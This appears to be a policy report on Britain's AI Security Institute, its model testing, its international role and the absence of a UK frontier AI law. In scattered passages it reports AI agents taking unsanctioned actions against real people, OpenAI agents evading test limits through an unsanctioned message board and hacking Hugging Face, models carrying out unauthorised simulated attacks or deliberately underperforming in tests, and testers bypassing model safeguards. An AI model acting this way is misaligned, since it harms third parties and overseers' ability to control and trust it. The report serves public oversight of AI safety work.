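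Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister, so a warning from his staff should reach Burnham quickly. However, Computer Weekly reported that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko worried the reorganisation would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and wanted an assurance that AISI would keep its momentum. De Zoete is also at least the third director in three years.

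The AI Security Institute has grown quickly. An early recruitment page mentions over 30 technical staff, and DSIT (2026) counted more than 100. Many came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities, although the government pays less than the companies do. Former company researchers know how the models work, but they may also have to judge the work of old colleagues.

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a financial year. DSIT had set aside £240 million for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends the new money over the same four years, it will have about £90 million a year. It also has priority use of public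 supercomputers, in a programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

### How AISI compares with its counterparts

DSIT called AISI "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security. AISI's main rival is the American body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which works in the country where most leading developers are based. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the American government has also run a classified testing process since June 2026. Outsiders can't compare that work with AISI's, so it is hard to prove DSIT's claim that AISI is ahead of the United States.

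Britain's claim to lead on AI safety is much easier to defend against everyone else. CEPA reports that when Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to judge the model's safety. Within a week, AISI had published an evaluation warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI also has more money than most of its counterparts. Canada's government, for instance, launched its own institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

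Baroness Lloyd said in March 2026 that other countries had created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image", according to Parallel Parliament. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, also describes AISI as a model for countries facing new risks from AI. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all set up institutes since 2024, and some of them probably looked to Britain. But the United States announced its institute in the same week that Britain launched AISI, so it could not have been copying a British success.

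### How AISI tests a model

AISI needs a company's permission to test a model before its release. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to let it use unreleased models. In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, who were then AISI's director and chief technology officer, describe how testers combine several methods.

Testers usually run automated tests of hundreds of questions to get a quick idea of what a model can do. Specialists in weapons or hacking then question it at length and try to make it do something dangerous. The Star describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot, in various ways, for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had designed for the job.

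The slowest method is a trial in which AISI asks novices or students to attempt a potentially harmful task and measures whether an AI model makes them better at it. A model may answer biology questions well without being much use to an amateur, who also needs practical skill, so questioning the model alone would not show how much it helps.

AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can retrain the model, add filters or limit who may use it. The developer then decides whether to release the model. AISI also shares findings with national security officials and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The public sees only some of the findings because the rest are too sensitive. Ilott and Leung say that AISI never endorses a model as safe, so a company cannot fairly present a test as official approval.

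### What the tests have found

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a developer acting on AISI's findings. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have allowed people to use it to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release, according to Parallel Parliament.

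This is better evidence of influence than anything Britain has achieved through declarations, because companies changed their products. But fixing a loophole costs a company much less than delaying a model, and AISI cannot require either. No one knows how many flaws its testers missed. CEPA says the testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. If so, developers' own checks are not good enough, and governments need an outside tester.

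In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an overview of two years of tests. It found that models' success at apprentice-level cyber-security tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. One model had completed a task that would need a person with up to ten years' experience. Success at hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% to over 40% in two years. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. Models could also help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

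Such figures are useful to governments that do not want to rely on companies' claims or classified American assessments, but they go out of date quickly. In a later study, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

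A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a company's model. After that time, criminals may be able to download a model with the same ability, and nobody can take it back. AISI can test open models without a company's permission, so this part of its work would continue even if American developers stopped co-operating.

AISI also studies how AI influences people. AISI says it published an experiment on persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, in the journal *Science*.

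AISI's tests can still make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails with little computing power may succeed with more time and attempts, which a hostile government could easily afford. AISI has also experimented with ways to detect models that deliberately do badly in tests.

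The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious accident during a routine cyber test in 2026, when, by its own account, AI agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI was right to disclose the incident and say what it was doing in response. But it had failed to keep control in one of its own tests, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries as part of his campaign to keep humans in control of AI.

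### The Inspect software

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. A researcher supplies tasks, any tools the model may use, and a rule for marking its answers, and can then run the same test on many models. AISI has published the code, so anyone can check or change it.

According to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers were already using Inspect by November 2024, when AISI released dozens of ready-made tests for it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Inspect's users now include independent evaluators and several national institutes, among them the American one.

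Nobody has to use Inspect, so its users presumably find it helpful. They can repeat each other's tests more easily, which makes it harder for one institute to publish a careless result. But they can still apply different standards. American officials could run a British test, get the same score as AISI, and decide that a risk Britain finds alarming is acceptable.

### The international network

Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. China was not among them, so Britain had again built a working group without the second-largest AI power. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, as saying he could imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

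AISI has worked most closely with its American counterpart. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to make their testing methods compatible, and had run several joint tests by November. In one, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testers used publicly known techniques to get past the model's safeguards in most cases. More recently, the institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American models. That finding matters to any government trying to judge how fast Chinese developers are catching up.

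The wider network has worked mainly on methods, for example in a joint exercise on testing models in different languages. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good testing practice and open questions. So far they have made more progress on measuring risks than on deciding what to do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

The network has also changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The new name describes what members do but not why. The change probably made it easier for Donald Trump's administration to stay involved, but it also removed a public statement that the members had a common aim.

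Lloyd said in March 2026 that Britain now co-ordinates the network and has separate agreements with the American and Singaporean institutes. As co-ordinator, it can suggest what members should work on next, and it will hear early about problems other institutes find. But members decide for themselves whether to adopt a method, so the co-ordinator has less power than the chair of a rule-making body.

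### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report as host of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the independent experts who write it, and AISI houses the secretariat that supports them. Government representatives on an advisory panel comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to include. They summarise existing research and do not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can support the same account of the evidence.

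An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The report drew on expertise from 30 countries, the UN and the European Union. About 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. Westminster Brief reported that a peer raised it in the House of Lords the same day, citing its finding that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected.

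In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also cited the report's first edition in a letter to Parliament, published by DSIT, writing that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But a British minister citing a report that Britain supports is weak evidence of influence abroad. The OECD consulted the report's writers for its paper on how AI might develop by 2030, and Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Both are stronger evidence, although Bengio was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers when Britain appointed him.

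The UN panel may also become a competitor. If it starts publishing full reports regularly, Britain will have to explain why governments need both its own report and the UN's, or offer its secretariat's experience to the UN.

### What outsiders think of AISI

Most outside assessments of AISI are favourable. According to CEPA, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found that AISI had done "world-leading work". CEPA's writer thinks London is for now the best place for an independent review of a dangerous model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and bringing technical talent into government. These are informed opinions, though some of CEPA's evidence came from Bradley, who is not a neutral source.

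The same writers see clear limits. CEPA points out that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments and does not cover every kind of risk. Other organisations specialise in particular risks. METR tests whether models can copy themselves without human help, and the London start-up Apollo Research tests whether they deceive people. AISI also has some tests in these areas. Bradley doubts that any single outside tester could set standards for the world.

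AISI's tests miss some harms. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's work on models before their release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). AISI could reply that it concentrates on dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and that other British bodies enforce the law on illegal images. But its founding paper also committed it to testing for harms to society. People who hear ministers call AISI world-leading may expect more protection than it can give.

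MPs have also complained about its accountability. In 2026 the Business and Trade Committee wrote to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members were away. Because much of AISI's work is secret, MPs have few ways other than meetings to find out whether it is doing its job well, though a new institute under pressure to test powerful models may have more urgent work than arranging them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers to see models as a gap in British policy.

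In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for Parliament's magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. But she describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies share models with AISI voluntarily, and they may become less willing to do so if politicians use its findings to argue for stricter laws. But if AISI keeps quiet to protect its access, its findings do less to protect the public.

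Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer count on early access to new models, because in September 2026 the White House asked companies to hold them back from it, and access took 17 days to return. They want AISI to do more work that does not depend on this access. Among other things, they propose that it help British AI-testing firms grow by developing Inspect into an industry standard and advising on what the government should require when it buys their services. This could help the economy, but it could conflict with their hope that AISI can be an honest broker between the AI superpowers. A foreign company might reasonably suspect that a British standard existed to win contracts for British firms.

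The research they propose on verification, meaning ways to check what others are doing with AI, would do more for Britain's diplomacy. Governments are unlikely to accept limits that hold back their own developers if they cannot tell whether their rivals are keeping to the same limits. AISI has the technical staff to work on this, and Britain could share the results with China as well as the United States.

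## Did Britain turn away from AI safety in 2025?

Britain turned away from part of AI safety in 2025. In February the government refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI. Three days later it removed "safety" from its testing institute's name and ruled out work on bias and free speech. But the institute went on studying how people might lose control of AI and expanded its work on some harms to society.

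### What the Paris statement said

The statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. They include China, India and every G7 country except Britain and the United States.

The signatories set six priorities: widening access to AI, making it trustworthy, encouraging innovation without letting a few firms dominate, protecting workers, limiting environmental damage and co-ordinating international governance. They also announced practical steps, including a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

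The signatories called for "a global reflection" on governance and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel. On safety, they called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they named in the paragraph on safety was to "information integrity", meaning whether people can trust what they read and see. Britain refused to sign the text, although it had hosted the Bletchley summit that the text praised.

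### Why Britain and the United States refused

A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later a culture minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated both reasons to a peer almost word for word.

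The complaint about national security was accurate. The statement does not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, which governments had discussed at Bletchley and in Seoul. It also lacks the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had wanted ready for Paris. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI was working with other governments, companies and academics on "specific thresholds". Their absence from the statement would have been a strong reason for Britain to refuse to sign, but neither the spokesperson nor Twycross mentioned it.

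A country could reject the statement out of concern for safety. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it because it found the text vague and unambitious, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The complaint about governance is less convincing. The Bletchley Declaration also left countries to develop their own policies, and a year after Paris Britain signed the similarly vague New Delhi Declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, added to the confusion when he said, in an interview reported by Brooksl, that Britain had signed up to "the vast majority" of a wide-ranging Paris agreement. Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, but not the main statement.

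The American government did not explain its refusal, as the Law Gazette pointed out. CSIS says the government reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral co-operation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The vice-president's speech in Paris fits that account, as he warned against "excessive regulation", wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias" and attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). In public, Britain wanted the statement to do more on governance, while the Americans wanted it to do less.

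These opposite reasons do not rule out American influence. Before the refusal became public, reports that Britain would not sign had followed reports of American concerns about the wording, according to Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025). Downing Street denied any connection, telling reporters, "This isn't about the US." But Britain has made the same choice as the United States on all five main government texts in the summit series. That could be a coincidence, since the two are close allies and five is a small number. It is harder to explain why Britain treated vagueness as a reason to refuse in Paris, where the Americans refused, but not in New Delhi, where they signed.

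Reactions in Britain were divided. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with "our US partners". The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be more of a signal to markets and trading partners than a major change of policy.

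### From safety to security

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and would not look into freedom of speech. They would continue to study chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the ways AI might "undermine human control". Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's work, although "security" usually suggests protection from hostile people.

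The government also gave the institute new work. It set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse images, and arranged for the institute to assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The American AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. But Kyle had described the partnership's purpose as assessing what the models could do, which is different from putting them to military use.

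Ministers presented the change as a new focus for the institute but also as a continuation of its existing work. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". In his interview he said the new name more honestly described what its staff already did. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start".

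Hogarth was only partly right. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, DSIT included both safety and security in the institute's scope and made effects on society one of four testing priorities. The table compares that plan with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025.

| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Included, with crime as a new subject |
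| Loss of human control | Included | Included, with more on prevention |
| Manipulation and psychological effects | Included | Included, as "human influence" |
| Effects on democracy | Included | Covered only in part, through political manipulation and mass AI-generated content |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not listed |
| Privacy | Included | Not listed |
| Jobs, unstable markets and overreliance on AI | Not listed | Included, as "societal resilience" |

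Kyle had some grounds for saying that the new name was more honest. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its blog posts, includes none from before the renaming that are mainly about bias. The institute seems to have dropped more a plan to study bias than an established programme. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle said that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing bias. He did not say that anyone would test unreleased frontier models for bias.

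### Did Britain follow Washington and leave a gap?

In November 2025, Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, made the most developed criticism of these changes. Rachovitsa says Britain played a significant part in building international co-operation on AI safety, but argues that in 2025 it adopted the US government's priorities, narrowed its institute's focus to security, and so left a serious gap in policymaking and research.

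Her evidence that Britain followed Washington is the two countries' shared refusal in Paris, the renaming of both their institutes, and their joint proposal to rename the international network of institutes. But Britain renamed its institute in February and the United States renamed its own in June, so Britain did not copy the American name. CSIS did hear rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name, and Kyle may have been anticipating what the new administration wanted.

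Rachovitsa reports that the network's members rejected the proposed change of name. But by February 2026, AISI was using the network's current name, which omits the word "safety". The other members had apparently relented, which supports her view that the two governments were pushing in the same direction.

But Britain and the United States moved apart on the network's practical work. The American institute stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, as Rachovitsa acknowledges, while Britain helped to lead both. AISI also agreed in May 2026 to share research with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

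That statement also counts against Rachovitsa's claim that Britain and the United States were "erasing" the language and expertise of AI safety. She has better evidence for the United States, where the standards agency told scientists working with the American institute to remove terms such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. For Britain, she cites changes in AISI's public material, such as replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". But in May 2025 AISI still described itself as the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research".

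Rachovitsa's argument that Britain narrowed the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) depends partly on what "security" means. She defines it as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, and says AISI now works only on security. By that definition she is wrong, because AISI also studies models that might cause harm on their own. Its alignment team, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, works on systems "not under human control". AISI also said that no known technical safeguard would be reliable once AI passed general human ability.

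AISI has since expanded this AI safety work. Its Alignment Project funds research on preventing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". By February 2026, AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for it and chosen a first group of 60 projects. In April, AISI reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

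Rachovitsa's strongest point is that risks remain speculative unless someone studies them. She quotes the head of South Korea's institute as saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". She also thinks the new research agenda leaves little room for work on societal resilience and human influence, although these are two of its six main risk areas. AISI's later actions are better evidence than this list, which does not show how much money or time each subject gets.

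In the summer of 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a new team that would study how people and businesses use AI. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team began with overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. AISI has also published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and why they flatter users. It measured how much AI helps workers with common tasks in a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit. Some of this work was published after Rachovitsa wrote, but the team and the study of voters were already public.

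She was right about bias. None of the posts AISI listed between the renaming and late October 2026 is about bias or discrimination. This leaves an odd gap in its work on society. Its research agenda prioritises sectors where people cannot control or consent to the AI they encounter, which could include decisions about benefits or loans. In such cases, AISI can study whether officials rely too much on a faulty system, but not whether the system treats one group worse than another.

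Birtwistle had warned of this in February 2025, saying the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. However, this gap is easier than most for other researchers to fill, because a university can test a released chatbot for bias without the secret knowledge that some weapons tests require. The International AI Safety Report also covers existing research on bias, privacy and the labour market.

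### Did the narrower remit protect the institute?

A more favourable reading is that dropping bias and free speech as topics protected AISI's funding and its access to American companies. Kyle came closest to making this case in Munich, where he said that AISI's tests were "not a barrier to market access" and praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that an institute's name hardly mattered as long as it worked on both misuse and technical faults. It compared looking only at misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane.

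The argument about access is plausible, because AISI relies on companies for early access to their models and Vance had just objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. A British body that judged the political or racial bias of American chatbots would have been easy to criticise on those grounds. AISI had published little on bias, so dropping the subject would have been an easy way to avoid that dispute.

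Subsequent events are consistent with this. On the day of the renaming, Anthropic signed an agreement with the government on using AI in public services, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with AISI. Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed a new one in May 2026 that includes societal resilience. The government also gave AISI more money. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all worked with AISI before the renaming, so there is no proof that they would have stopped without it. The protection also had a downside, because AISI gave up a subject partly for political reasons, and a government or company that dislikes its work on loss of control may now expect it to give up that work too.

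Rachovitsa's argument has held up better for Britain's diplomacy than for its research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept producing evidence on loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate in tests of skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had not seen a model try to do this spontaneously. Ministers made little use of such findings abroad, including at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and the G7's Evian summit in June 2026. Britain did not make human control of AI a central aim of its diplomacy again until Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact in November 2026.

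## Can Britain lead abroad without a frontier AI law at home?

Britain has hosted summits and tested models without a frontier AI law, so it does not need one to bring states together or offer expertise. But Britain will find it harder to persuade other governments to impose duties on AI developers that it has not imposed itself. Labour promised such a law in 2024 but has not introduced a bill, and in the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees called for legislation.

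### The law Labour promised

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 relied on existing regulators to apply its five principles in their own fields. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banking. This leaves nobody in charge of a general-purpose model before it is put to a particular use, which is when AISI most wants to test it.

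The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) accepted this approach with reservations. According to Wired-Gov, the committee worried that regulators had too little money compared with the big developers. It wanted the next government to name any company that withheld a model from AISI, and to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to need more powers.

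Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By September, ministers were reportedly planning a narrow bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a public body at arm's length from ministers. If the bill had passed, a company that broke its Seoul promises might have faced a penalty as well as criticism.

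The bill never appeared. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" on rules it was supposed to introduce in that parliamentary session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also said companies were having to prepare for possibly heavy-handed measures without knowing what they would be.

That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself did things their operators had not intended. Kanishka Narayan, who had become AI minister with a seat in cabinet, described the incidents to Parliament in September (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). He did not commit to a bill. Narayan (2026) told the Labour MP Liam Byrne in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government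 would not "look to law alone" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

Byrne chairs the Commons committee that questioned senior officials the next day. He said the officials admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

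Andy Burnham then put international principles ahead of a British bill. On 30 November he set out four principles for the G20 to discuss, and on 6 December his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law. Reynolds said that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Labour, which had promised less than two and a half years earlier to impose binding rules on AI companies itself, was now waiting for other countries to agree.

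### What AISI cannot make a company do

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, says that voluntary co-operation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe.

Companies have already refused access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would let AISI test its new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. When a company refuses, AISI can ask again, ask ministers to complain, or test the model once it is on sale, when criminals can already use any flaw it finds. AISI later regained access, but Britain had no legal power to demand it, and the companies had broken no law by refusing.

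Hidden incidents are a harder problem, because AISI may not know to ask about them. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to get round the limits of a test, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. The public knows about the incident partly because OpenAI reported it. A company that kept a similar one quiet would break no British law on frontier AI, though it might break another law, such as the duty to report some leaks of personal data. AISI would probably have to hear about it from a victim or a whistleblower.

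The third case is a dispute about a test result. Suppose AISI found that a new model could help an amateur attack a power station, and the developer said its filters were good enough. AISI could show the developer its evidence, warn ministers and the security services, and publish its conclusion. Publishing the details might help attackers, and the developer might then not share its next model. AISI could not delay the release, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that Britain's regulators can't either. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools recently broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, but no test result would legally oblige a company to halt a release.

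The European Commission has stronger powers in all three cases. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, and the Commission can restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had little time to use these powers and lacks AISI's three years of experience in testing unreleased models, but a developer that disagrees with it has to argue its case and cannot simply go ahead, as it could if it disagreed with AISI.

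### The committee's ten gaps

These three weaknesses are among ten gaps the committee found in British policy. Several of the gaps correspond to principles that Burnham now wants other countries to accept. The first principle is control, meaning that AI does what people want and they can intervene when it goes wrong. The second is transparency, including rapid reporting of incidents. The third is verification by independent experts, possibly working inside the companies. The last is "AI for good", which includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

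| Gap | What is missing in Britain | Closest of Burnham's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risks | A definition of how much risk is too much | None |
| Access to models | A legal power to see them | Verification, in part |
| Safety claims | Independent checks on what companies say | Verification |
| Internal use, training and containment | Enough control over models before release | Control, in part |
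| Evidence before release | A duty to show that a model is safe | Transparency, in part |
| Incidents | A duty to report them | Transparency |
| Power to stop | A legal power to restrict or halt a release | Control, in part |
| Irreversible release | Enough safeguards for models that nobody can recall | AI for good, in part |
| Liability and redress | An adequate way for victims to get a remedy | None |
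| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who report dangers | None |

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed much of the committee's report, according to the transcript Byrne published. Britain is therefore asking other governments to agree to incident reporting and independent verification, but requires neither from developers at home.

The missing definition of acceptable risk is the most important gap and the hardest to fill. A power to stop a release is hard to use fairly if nobody has said when a model becomes too dangerous. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should make these decisions. At present, companies make them in safety frameworks that they can rewrite.

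The committee proposes five approaches to fill the gaps: targeted laws for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It warns that each has limits if pursued alone. This is its main difference from Burnham, who wants to start with the international part.

The committee sees "a window of opportunity" for Britain's role abroad and has asked for evidence on a global convention. It also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance and gain influence over how AI develops by selling other countries the means to check it. That depends on there being demand for the checks. A law requiring developers to show their models were safe would create customers at home more reliably than a voluntary system does.

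The committee argues that safety rules would help the economy, because people will not use AI widely if they do not trust it. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity. In their 2023 white paper, ministers made the same argument about trust but, unlike the committee, concluded that new law was not needed.

### The case for a wider law

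The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for a much broader bill. The committee of MPs and peers held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. It was more concerned with people harmed by AI today than with models escaping human control. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

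The committee objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, an employer that buys software that wrongly flags its staff may be liable for a fault it could not see. The committee wants duties at every stage of the supply chain, with responsibility falling on whoever can best prevent the harm. It also wants a single AI regulator, a ban on some uses, and prior approval for others that are high-risk.

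This would bring Britain closer to the EU's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk and bans some uses. But a bill that covered hiring, policing and privacy as well as frontier models would take longer to write and attract more opponents. The narrow bill of 2024 would have protected fewer people, but it could have dealt with the companies' broken safety promises sooner. The Tony Blair Institute suggested starting with a narrow bill, but only if the government also published a timetable for filling the other gaps.

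Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, said that no country yet has AI legislation that is "fit for purpose". If he is right, Britain is not the only country without adequate legislation, and a good British law could still set an example.

### A treaty Britain signed but has not ratified

Britain still has to act on an international AI agreement it has already signed. Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, according to the UK government's *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024).

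The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires states to make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a benefits office used an algorithm to help decide a claim that affected someone's rights, the claimant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and have somewhere to complain. States must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, including tests before first use where appropriate, and must consider whether to ban any uses.

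Governments have more choice about other private companies. They can apply the convention's principles directly to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty register. The EU will use its AI Act. Britain can wait until it ratifies the convention to announce its choice.

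The convention would not solve AISI's problems. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights, so it would seldom apply to an unreleased frontier model. Within two years of joining, states must report on what they have done, but the convention does not provide for fines.

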